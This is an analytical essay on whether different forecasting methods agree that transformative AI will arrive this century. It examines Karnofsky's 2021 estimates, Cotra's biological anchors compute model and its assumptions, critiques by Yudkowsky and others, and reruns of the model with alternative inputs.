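# Do different forecasting methods agree that transformative AI is likely this century?

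## What exactly is claimed, and what would make it robust?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers have estimated when it might arrive by asking AI experts, projecting the growth of computing power, and reasoning from economic history or from how long people have been trying to build it. These methods appear to have little in common, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence than any single forecast.

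An influential argument that they do support one another came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. In September 2021 Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The last of these is a century probability, meaning the probability a forecast gives to transformative AI arriving by the end of 2100. (Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.)

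### The 2021 table

Karnofsky's figures are his overall judgement rather than the output of a formula. He formed it after reading a set of technical reports, many of them by Open Philanthropy's own staff.

Two of his sources give probabilities for specific dates, which he took more or less at face value. One is a 2017 paper for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers. The other is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which uses quantities in biology, such as the size of the human brain, to estimate how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford it.

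The rest of the material is more indirect. Tom Davidson used a semi-informative prior to estimate the chance of advanced AI from little more than how long and how hard people have tried without success. David Roodman projected future world economic growth from its long history, and Davidson, in a separate report, asked whether economics rules out "explosive" growth of more than 30% a year. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old predictions about AI to see how much hype there had been. Karnofsky also addressed the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one.

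| Approach | Karnofsky's heading | What he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Probability estimate | About 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060, 70% by 2100; much later dates when the question had slightly different wording |
| Biological anchors model | Probability estimate | More than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055, about 80% by 2100 |
| Semi-informative prior | Burden of proof | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060, 20% by 2100 |
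| Roodman's growth projection | Burden of proof | Explosive growth starting between 2043 and 2065 |
| Davidson's growth report | Burden of proof | Economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century |
| Muehlhauser's review of past forecasts | Burden of proof | Hype peaked in 1956–1973, and people commonly exaggerate it |
| "Most important century" objection | Burden of proof | This century looks unusual even before AI comes into it |

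The middle column matters more than it may seem to. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post Karnofsky published the month before, explains what he meant by a burden of proof. Many people's first reaction to the idea of transformative AI this century is that it is too wild to believe. He took that reaction to imply that some simple way of looking at the question makes the idea very unlikely, and he looked for one. In his scheme, Davidson's 20% is therefore a starting point that detailed evidence about AI can shift. He described Davidson's figures as lower than his own "but not much lower". He also said explicitly that he was not offering Roodman's projection as a mainline forecast.

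Karnofsky claimed that two direct estimates are fairly close to each other and that the other considerations give no strong reason to reject them. He did not claim that every method reaches the same figure, and the probabilities for this century in his table range from 20% to 80%.

The "most important century" row is the only one where Karnofsky admitted that a gap remained. Counting centuries gives any single one a chance of perhaps 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 of being the most important. Karnofsky argued for the top of that range, but his own estimate of 15–30% was still about a hundred times higher. That estimate, however, requires more than the arrival of transformative AI. Humans must also soon stop being the main force in world events and, in the fullest form of the claim, whatever replaces them must be able to build a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Transformative AI could arrive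 in 2070 without any of this following, so the row is only loosely relevant to the arrival date.

### What has to arrive

A reader who compares the percentages in the table is comparing forecasts of different events. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed these forecasts in January 2023, attached the same warning to its own comparison. The main targets are these:

| Target | What has to be true | Who uses it |
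|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (2016 definition) | AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology; or it can do the majority of 2016's jobs, by number or by wages, at similar cost; or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance itself drives a comparable transition | Karnofsky |
| Transformative AI (growth definition) | Software would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever that was profitable | Cotra |
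| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Programs can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money | Davidson's semi-informative prior |
| High-level, or human-level, machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | The survey |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply | The survey, with a different set of respondents |
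| Explosive growth | The world economy actually grows by more than 30% a year | The growth reports |

Transformative AI requires the least ability of these milestones. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, designed the term to be less restrictive than AGI or high-level machine intelligence. Anything that met those standards would probably count as transformative, but a transformative AI need not meet them. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might greatly speed up technological progress while being very bad at most jobs.

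AGI is harder, and high-level machine intelligence is harder still, because it covers every task and not only the cognitive ones. Full automation of labour should be about as hard as high-level machine intelligence, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but survey respondents expect it much later. The median answers in a 2023 survey were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to deployment, though the survey question asked only when such machines could exist.

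Explosive growth is the most demanding target because it is an outcome rather than an ability. The AI has to exist, firms have to adopt it, and nothing else, such as energy or regulation, can hold the economy back. Cotra's growth definition avoids this because it depends on what the software would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, so AI could be transformative in her sense while growth statistics barely moved.

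Karnofsky knew that his table mixed targets. He argued in a footnote that every row concerns something at least as capable as the AI he had in mind, which could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. If so, the figures should slightly understate the chance of transformative AI. That seems right if the forecast is about capability, but it is less convincing if the forecast is about change in society, because AGI could exist for years before society changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that his conceptual definition (a transition as big as the Industrial Revolution) and his detailed one (the first row of the table above) do not strictly imply each other.

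The term "transformative" is also somewhat vague. The world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so a determined reader could argue that ordinary software has already been transformative. Open Philanthropy published a separate note to stress that it meant an extremely large change, well beyond what people usually call a "transformative technology".

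### Compute, dates and views

Much of the debate is about computing power. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The numbers are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^24. Cotra's model, as Epoch AI describes it, estimates when an AI project could get enough training compute for a transformative model.

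In addition to hardware and money, AI development depends on algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms.

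A forecast built from causes like these is an inside-view forecast. An outside-view forecast relies on base rates or long historical patterns and uses little detail about AI. The distinction goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo in 1993, according to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms*. Cotra's model is an inside-view forecast, while Davidson's prior and Roodman's projection are outside-view forecasts. Surveys don't fit either label well. Epoch AI classes them as judgement-based, since respondents give dates without an explicit model and may base them on anything.

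Forecasters often summarise a result by its median date, the year by which they give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving. Forecasts with similar median dates can still differ about later years. The survey, Cotra's model and Karnofsky's own view have median dates within about five years of each other. But if the median date passed without transformative AI, the chance of it arriving in the rest of the century, calculated from the table, would be about 60% on Cotra's model, 40% on the survey and one third on Karnofsky's view. Davidson's prior has no median date before 2100.

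### Three meanings of "robust"

A forecast is robust to its inputs if its result still holds when the assumptions inside a single model change. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson varied, among other things, how easy AGI looked at the outset, when serious research began, and how much weight to put on AGI being impossible. His probability of AGI by 2100 was 5% with the low-end settings, 20% with the central ones and 35% with the high-end ones. The chance is below even across that whole range, though arguably never negligible. But varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the structure of the model, since every setting would share it. Davidson does argue that a different framework would give similar answers, because the answers depend mostly on his choice of inputs.

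A result can also be robust across methods, when several of them produce it. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the methods are, meaning how little the errors of one help predict the errors of another. Five forecasts that all rely on the same guess about the future price of chips are closer to one forecast than to five. It also depends on what the methods agree about, because forecasts can all move in the same direction and still be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they call this "directional signal" robust. In the same passage, they warn that the dates themselves remain highly sensitive to definitions and methods.

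A forecast can also be robust against events, meaning that what happened afterwards bore it out. Nobody can yet score a probability for 2100, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to check its calibration. But we can check intermediate steps, such as the growth of training compute or of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and the testers were running out of tasks long enough to measure them. Such progress can confirm a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2026, but it is much weaker evidence that those abilities will lead to a transformed society.

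Karnofsky has used "robustness" differently, to predict how further investigation would turn out. In 2016 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least 1% "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident in the first case, and highly confident in the second, that a maximally thorough investigation would end with a figure at least that high.

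### Acting without a consensus

By 2021 sceptics had a different complaint, that no robust expert consensus supported these claims. Karnofsky agreed. He said that his claims contradicted no consensus and that outside experts had reviewed most of the reports (though not Roodman's), but that the subject had no field of its own. He doubted it would ever have an obvious academic home, since it resembles election forecasting more than political science. He also didn't want to leave it to AI researchers, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

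He granted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but gave three reasons for rejecting the conclusion that people should ignore the hypothesis until a mature field exists.

- There may not be time. Karnofsky compared the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and to a version of climate change in which emissions had only just begun to rise and climate science did not exist. Waiting decades for the science would have been a very bad idea.
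- Publishing the argument is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. He cited "Cunningham's Law", that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one.
- Someone who always insists on consensus will never be early to an important problem. Karnofsky thought it acceptable to run "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" to avoid that.

The appeals to time and to being early concern how to act under uncertainty. They would be nearly as strong if the probability of transformative AI this century were 20%, and they don't raise that probability. The point about criticism could in principle raise it, because an argument that holds up under serious criticism deserves more belief, and Karnofsky reported believing his more strongly after the reviews. But he also allowed that the people with the best rebuttals might find the subject too silly to engage with. Five years later, Sarma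 and colleagues still list independent validation of the influential models among the things the field lacks.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The strong claim is that forecasting methods agree that transformative AI is likely this century. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that no method gives transformative AI a negligible probability of arriving by then.

Karnofsky's table supports the weak claim quite well. Its lowest probability for this century is Davidson's 20%, and even Davidson's low-end settings give 5%, a chance most people wouldn't ignore for an event of this size. The table supports the strong claim less well, because only three rows give a probability for this century and one of them is Davidson's 20%. Roodman's dates would help, but Karnofsky declined to use them as a forecast.

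What Karnofsky's own two thirds requires is that detailed evidence about AI should outweigh a sceptical starting point, and one can work out roughly by how much. Moving from 20% to two thirds means moving from odds of 1:4 to odds of 2:1. The evidence would have to be eight times as probable in a world where transformative AI arrives this century as in a world where it doesn't. Starting from Davidson's low-end 5%, the factor is 38, and from his high-end 35% it is a little under 4. (His prior is for AGI, so the factor needed for the easier target may be somewhat smaller.)

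In 2021 Karnofsky gave most of that weight to Cotra's model because he suspected that the survey respondents hadn't thought very hard about their answers. That November, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the model, but defended it as a way to set bounds on the date rather than estimate it precisely.

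## How does the compute-based model reach its forecast?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then projected how growing budgets, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make that training affordable. She released the report as a draft, and in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

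The calculation concerns a single AI model, trained in one very large run, whose copies would together transform the world. In *Biological Anchors*, his review of the report, Scott Alexander (2022) says Cotra thought many interacting AI projects might be a more likely route to transformative AI, but found the single run useful as a bound.

In a 2022 summary of the model, Epoch AI gives two historical reasons for focusing on compute, even though AI developers also need ideas and data. Researchers proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades before they had enough compute to make them competitive. Compute had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved by a factor of 44 since 2012.

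### The brain's computing power

Most of the anchors depend on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Cotra's Open Philanthropy colleague Joseph Carlsmith, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Cotra centred her own estimate on 10^15. A simple calculation from the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, gives a similar figure. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and one signal is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP.

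Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000. As one reason to doubt the simple count, Alexander mentions research suggesting that some computation happens inside dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. He thought the range was wide enough to cover such complications unless they all pushed the estimate in the same direction.

Cotra then assumed that a transformative AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the AI takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. The factor of ten is a judgement based partly on comparing human technologies with their natural counterparts, which tend to use less energy, and partly on comparing AI systems with animals. One comparison matched an AI that plays the video game StarCraft with a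 honeybee, on the grounds that the two had similar computing power and were about equally impressive, though Alexander said he had no idea what that meant.

### From brain size to training compute

The figure of 10^16 FLOP per second is for running the AI. Training it takes far more computation, because it has to work through an enormous number of examples, and larger networks need more of them. A network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra assumed that a transformative AI would have about the same ratio of computation to parameters as the large neural networks of 2020. That gave her about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and roughly 2,000 times as many as in GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

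She calculated the training compute with this formula:

**Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α**

- F is the number of FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change has made the AI better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K·P^α is the number of examples needed. Cotra drew K and α from theory and from experiments with existing networks, and used values of about 1,700 and 0.8.

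The horizon, the least familiar of these, is how long it takes to learn the result of a decision. Alexander gives the example of a gambler at a slot machine, who learns the result in a second, and a company founder, who may wait ten years. Training takes relatively little compute if an AI can learn what it needs from tasks with short horizons, but many orders of magnitude more if it needs millions of attempts at tasks with long ones.

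Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts from the claim that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The usual training methods are far less efficient. Professional Dota players train for a few years, but OpenAI's system for the game needed 7,000 years of play. So developers might have to train an AI to be good at learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution seems to have given animals this ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, and meta-learning might need feedback on a similar timescale.

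She also saw several ways around this. Human raters can reward a promising step long before its results are known, much as adults praise children for doing homework. An AI might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills matter less than they seem to. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system won with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

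It is hard to say how these considerations balance, and modest differences of opinion lead to very different horizons. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed fraction of the training examples can have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder can have the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. She therefore split the range into three anchors: short (one second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). According to Karnofsky, technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought that the important tasks would all turn out to be at the short end of the range, where training takes the least compute.

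The medium-horizon anchor shows how the formula works:

1. F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.
2. The middle of the horizon range is 8.8 hours, so H is about 32,000 seconds.
3. With 3 × 10^14 parameters, the number of examples is 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14. That is roughly two per parameter.
4. Multiplying the three gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of midpoints, and her median was somewhat lower, at about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a training run of that size would have cost about $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.

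### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The other three anchors are based more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain does while a person grows up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^24 FLOP in about a billion seconds, or 32 years. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing AI.

Cotra thought this estimate was much too low. AlphaStar had needed 10,000 human lifetimes of experience and GPT-3 about 100, and neither was transformative. Babies may also be born with evolved knowledge, such as how to recognize faces or how language is structured. She raised the median by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10^27.

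She then adjusted all the anchors to reflect that no company had yet built a transformative AI. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and if a transformative AI needed little more compute than AlphaStar, some company would probably have built one already. So she ruled out values below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which raised its median to 10^28, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability. The other anchors hardly changed.

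The genome anchor starts from the idea that evolution searched through genomes, which are compact recipes for building brains, rather than through all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra used the same formula as before with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and a horizon of one to 32 years, and got a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP. She doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but found the genome more plausible as a guide to how much long-horizon training an ordinary network would need.

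Some evidence counted against both versions. Her usual formula implies that training an AI that learns new video games as quickly as people do would cost about $200 million, which could explain why nobody had done it by 2020. If the size of the genome set the cost, training would cost only a few million dollars, and somebody probably would have done it by then.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra took this period to be about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. This gives 10^25 FLOP per second, and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

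### Weighing the anchors

| Anchor | How Cotra estimated it | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation over 32 years, times 1,000, with low values discounted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Formula, with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
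| Long horizon | Formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^16 seconds at 10^25 FLOP per second | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary swaps the short-horizon and long-horizon weights.)

The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude, so the forecast depends heavily on their weights. Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the highest compute estimates. She gave a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, partly because AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than one second of evolution. She thought one could defend a 25% chance that all the anchors are too low, but didn't see how anyone could defend 50%.

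She then estimated an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's compute or less would be enough, and divided that 80% among the anchors that require less compute according to how plausible she found them. She could see how someone else might put the total closer to one third.

### What developers could afford

Three trends determine when a training run becomes affordable.

| Trend | Growth | Cap |
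|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year |
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years | Levels off after six orders of magnitude |
| Compute needed, as algorithms improve | Halves every two to three years | Two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |

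Cotra derived the spending path by estimating what companies would pay for a whole project and how much of that would go on compute for the final training run, as *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* describes. The cap of 1% of GDP reflects earlier national megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion, far more than companies were spending on AI at the time.

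The figure for hardware was slightly optimistic compared with recent trends. Alexander reports that the price of compute had lately been halving only every three to four years, but Cotra had heard promising reports about upcoming chips. For algorithms, she relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because image recognition was simpler and better understood.

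The model caps these trends because they can't continue forever. It limits algorithmic progress to two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor, and five for the evolution anchor. The last two limits are presumably higher because a very wasteful way of building AI leaves more room for improvement.

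The median medium-horizon run, which would have cost thousands of times world output in 2020, becomes affordable in about 2045. By then the price of compute would have halved ten times since 2020, so a dollar would buy about 10^20 FLOP. One percent of American GDP would be around $470 billion, enough for about 5 × 10^31 FLOP. If the compute needed had also halved ten times, it would have fallen from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which is within that budget. Hardware and algorithms each contribute about three orders of magnitude to the change in affordability, and higher spending contributes more than five.

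### From affordability to a probability

To get a probability for a given year, Cotra worked out the chance, for each anchor, that somebody could afford the compute needed. She multiplied each chance by the anchor's weight and added up the results. In 2045, for instance, the medium-horizon anchor has roughly a 50% chance of being affordable and a weight of 30%, so it contributes about 15 percentage points. The 10% weight on "none of these" contributes nothing, because Cotra made the "somewhat conservative" assumption that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

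Epoch AI reports that the model gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median date of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that the model had also given about 15% by 2036, and that these figures were close to her overall view at the time.

The model's 78% probability for 2100 depends less on growth rates than its median date does. By 2100, hardware prices and algorithms would both have reached their caps, and 1% of American GDP would be about $2.4 trillion, enough to buy some 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Even the median long-horizon training run would need only about 10^34 FLOP. Most of the uncertainty about 2100 is therefore about which anchor is right, and the 78% is close to the 80% probability that Cotra had assigned by judgement to the long-horizon anchor or one requiring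 less compute. Somebody who assigned those anchors a probability of one third could get a much lower probability for 2100 from the same trends.

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach. Cotra gave every anchor some weight and blended them, which treats them as rival hypotheses and produces a very wide distribution. One could instead treat them as separate measurements of the same quantity. The standard Bayesian rule would then give more weight to the more precise anchors, and the result would be narrower than any of them. But this only makes sense if the measurements have independent errors, and five of the six anchors use the same estimate of the brain's computation. Blending seems safer, though the answer then depends heavily on the weights.

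### Does biology constrain engineers?

Others had used the brain's computing power to forecast AI before Cotra. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the date at 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, later used similar reasoning to give human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028.

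Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware, which reached the predicted level two years sooner than he projected, but human-level AI did not follow. One explanation, from Cotra's approach, is that a computer as powerful as a brain might be able to run a human-level AI but could not train one. Relatedly, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate of the brain's computing power plays a different role in Cotra's work than such estimates did in Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

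Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and was one of the first people to work on AI safety, thought this missed the deeper problem. In December 2021 he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a long essay in the form of a fictional dialogue, which Alexander quotes at length. Yudkowsky argued that Moravec, besides forgetting about training, had no idea how an AI would use computation, and so had no reason to expect it to need as much as a brain.

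Yudkowsky argued that we can't use the brain's computation to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first human-level AI will. He compared computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they will also use computation in different ways, and that we find the comparison of computation more persuasive only because we understand computation in brains less well.

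Yudkowsky also objected to the treatment of algorithmic progress. A steady halving of the compute needed describes people doing the same thing with less and less compute. He expected the builders of human-level AI to do something different, which would make the calculation irrelevant. He suggested testing the assumption on the past. If algorithms improve at Cotra's rate, it should have been possible to match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, using the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because deep learning had barely begun in 2006.

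Commenters on LessWrong mostly defended compute as a guide to progress, without claiming that old methods could do anything given enough of it. The researcher Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown far more than the human effort going into AI, and that researchers tend to develop new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with. Mark Xu suggested that more compute helps each method only within a certain range, and that new methods help mainly by extending this range.

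Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, offered evidence from chess. With modern software, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about one-fiftieth of the computation the actual winner used. Better hardware had made that computation far more than 1,000 times cheaper. This comparison suggests that hardware mattered more, but Christiano pointed out that the result is different if the target is the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach it however much computation they had.

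A steady halving of the compute required is therefore a fair description of progress towards a level of performance that existing methods can already reach with enough compute. Whether it also describes progress towards transformative AI depends on whether the methods of 2020 could have produced it with enough compute, which Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree about.

In a review attached to *Draft report on AI timelines*, one reader defended the framework by arguing that it assumes very little, because somebody who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher compute requirement and a slower rate of decline. This is a good defence of the framework but not of the forecast. If the framework can accommodate almost any view about data and algorithms, the dates come from the views people put into it.

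Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's median date was too late. He expected new methods to make training less like evolution and more like a human childhood, so that it would need less compute and AI would arrive sooner. But a missing insight could also take decades to find, and Moravec had expected AI too early. So far, Yudkowsky looks right about the direction of the error. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", though it also finds that most of Cotra's assumptions held up better than those of her critics.

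His last argument was more about forecasters than about the model. "Platt's law" is the joke that people always predict strong AI in about 30 years, and Cotra's median date was 32 years away. Alexander says Matthew Barnett tested the law against a dataset of past predictions. It fitted the full dataset poorly, but fitted better after Barnett removed predictions for dates beyond 2100, a choice he called arbitrary. The median forecast was then 25 years away. This is suggestive, but it doesn't identify an error in Cotra's calculation.

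### The evolution anchor and Karnofsky's reply

People often treat the evolution anchor as an upper limit because developers could repeat what evolution did if nothing cleverer works. Karnofsky considered it very conservative, since machine learning makes much faster progress than natural selection. Cotra noted that populations in nature were probably far larger than they needed to be, and that natural selection gives a very noisy signal of which animals are more intelligent.

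But 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating enough of the animals' environment to reward intelligence. Cotra thought running the AI would probably take more compute than running its environment, but she wasn't confident. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that this assumption is too weak a basis for an upper limit. It is reasonable for the lifetime and neural-network anchors, which involve training environments like those of today, but much less so for a rerun of evolution. Her 10% reserve doesn't cover the problem, because she estimated it assuming developers would have the data and environments they needed.

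The objection hardly affects the model's median date, because the evolution anchor has a weight of only 10% and contributes late in the century. It matters more for Karnofsky's defence of the model.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from one giant run of trial and error, and that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. He contrasted Cotra's model with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Her model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data. A breakthrough could also bring transformative AI much sooner than the model implies.

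He concluded from it that compute would soon stop being scarce. By 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have done. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060 and "significantly surprised" if it had not by 2100. On most subjects mild surprise would mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof.

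He also said he could sympathise with other estimates, ranging from 10% to 50% for 2036, 25% to 75% for 2060, and about one third to 90% for 2100.

This answers part of Yudkowsky's critique. If compute becomes abundant, it matters less whether a transformative AI needs 10^31 or 10^35 FLOP, and Karnofsky doesn't need a precise comparison between brains and computers. But he still has to assume that researchers will solve the remaining problems within a few decades of having enough compute, and the model contains no evidence about that. His own bounds allow for this doubt, because they include a one-third probability of transformative AI by 2100, which is well above negligible but still less likely than not.

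## Which assumptions decide the compute model's figure, and how have they fared?

In Cotra's model, growth rates affect the median date much more than the probability of transformative AI by 2100, which is why Karnofsky could base his defence on the 2100 figure. That figure depends mostly on where growth stops and on how likely Cotra thought it was that all her anchors were too low.

### Where the 78% comes from

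Cotra set aside a 10% chance that none of her hypotheses about the compute required is right. She counted that 10% as no transformative AI this century, so her model can never give more than 90%. About 87% of the remaining probability is on amounts of compute that the model projects developers can afford by 2100, which gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by then (90% × 87%).

The missing 12 percentage points come mainly from the anchors that require the most compute. Karnofsky reports that the evolution anchor alone gives about a 50% chance by 2100. It has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about five of the missing points. Most of the rest presumably come from the upper part of the long-horizon anchor.

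The reserve matters at least as much, and calculating its effect doesn't require a growth rate. Cotra thought a reserve of 25% was defensible but 50% was not. If she had changed nothing else, a 25% reserve would have given a century probability of 65%, close to Karnofsky's two thirds, and a 50% reserve would have given 43%.

Cotra also gave the range of views she considered plausible, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets out. Her plausible median dates for transformative AI ran from about 2040 to about 2090. She could imagine settling on a probability anywhere from 60% to 90% that it arrives by 2100, but called this view even more tentative than her view of the median. These ranges are her judgements about what somebody could reasonably believe, not formal confidence intervals.

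Two other groups put their own numbers into the model. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, published *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He assumed faster algorithmic progress and that a transformative AI would need about a third as much computation as the brain, while Cotra had assumed ten times as much. He also removed most of the weight from the evolution and genome anchors. His median date was 2036, and his model reached a 75% probability in 2052, compared with 2085 in Cotra's. But his weights still add up to 90%, so his probability of transformative AI this century can't be more than 12 points above hers.

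The other numbers came from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked roughly 30 of them to predict chip prices, spending on the largest training run and progress in image recognition. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar fed their answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's anchors.

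| Inputs | Median date | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's best guess | 2036 | At most 90% |
| Cotra's most aggressive plausible view | 2040 | 90% |
| Cotra's best guess | 2052 | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | About 2065 | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | About 2090 | 60% |
| Cotra's most conservative plausible view | 2090 | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | After 2100 | 31% |

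(The superforecasters' outer rows are roughly a 90% confidence interval for the group's median answer, so individual superforecasters disagreed by more than this.)

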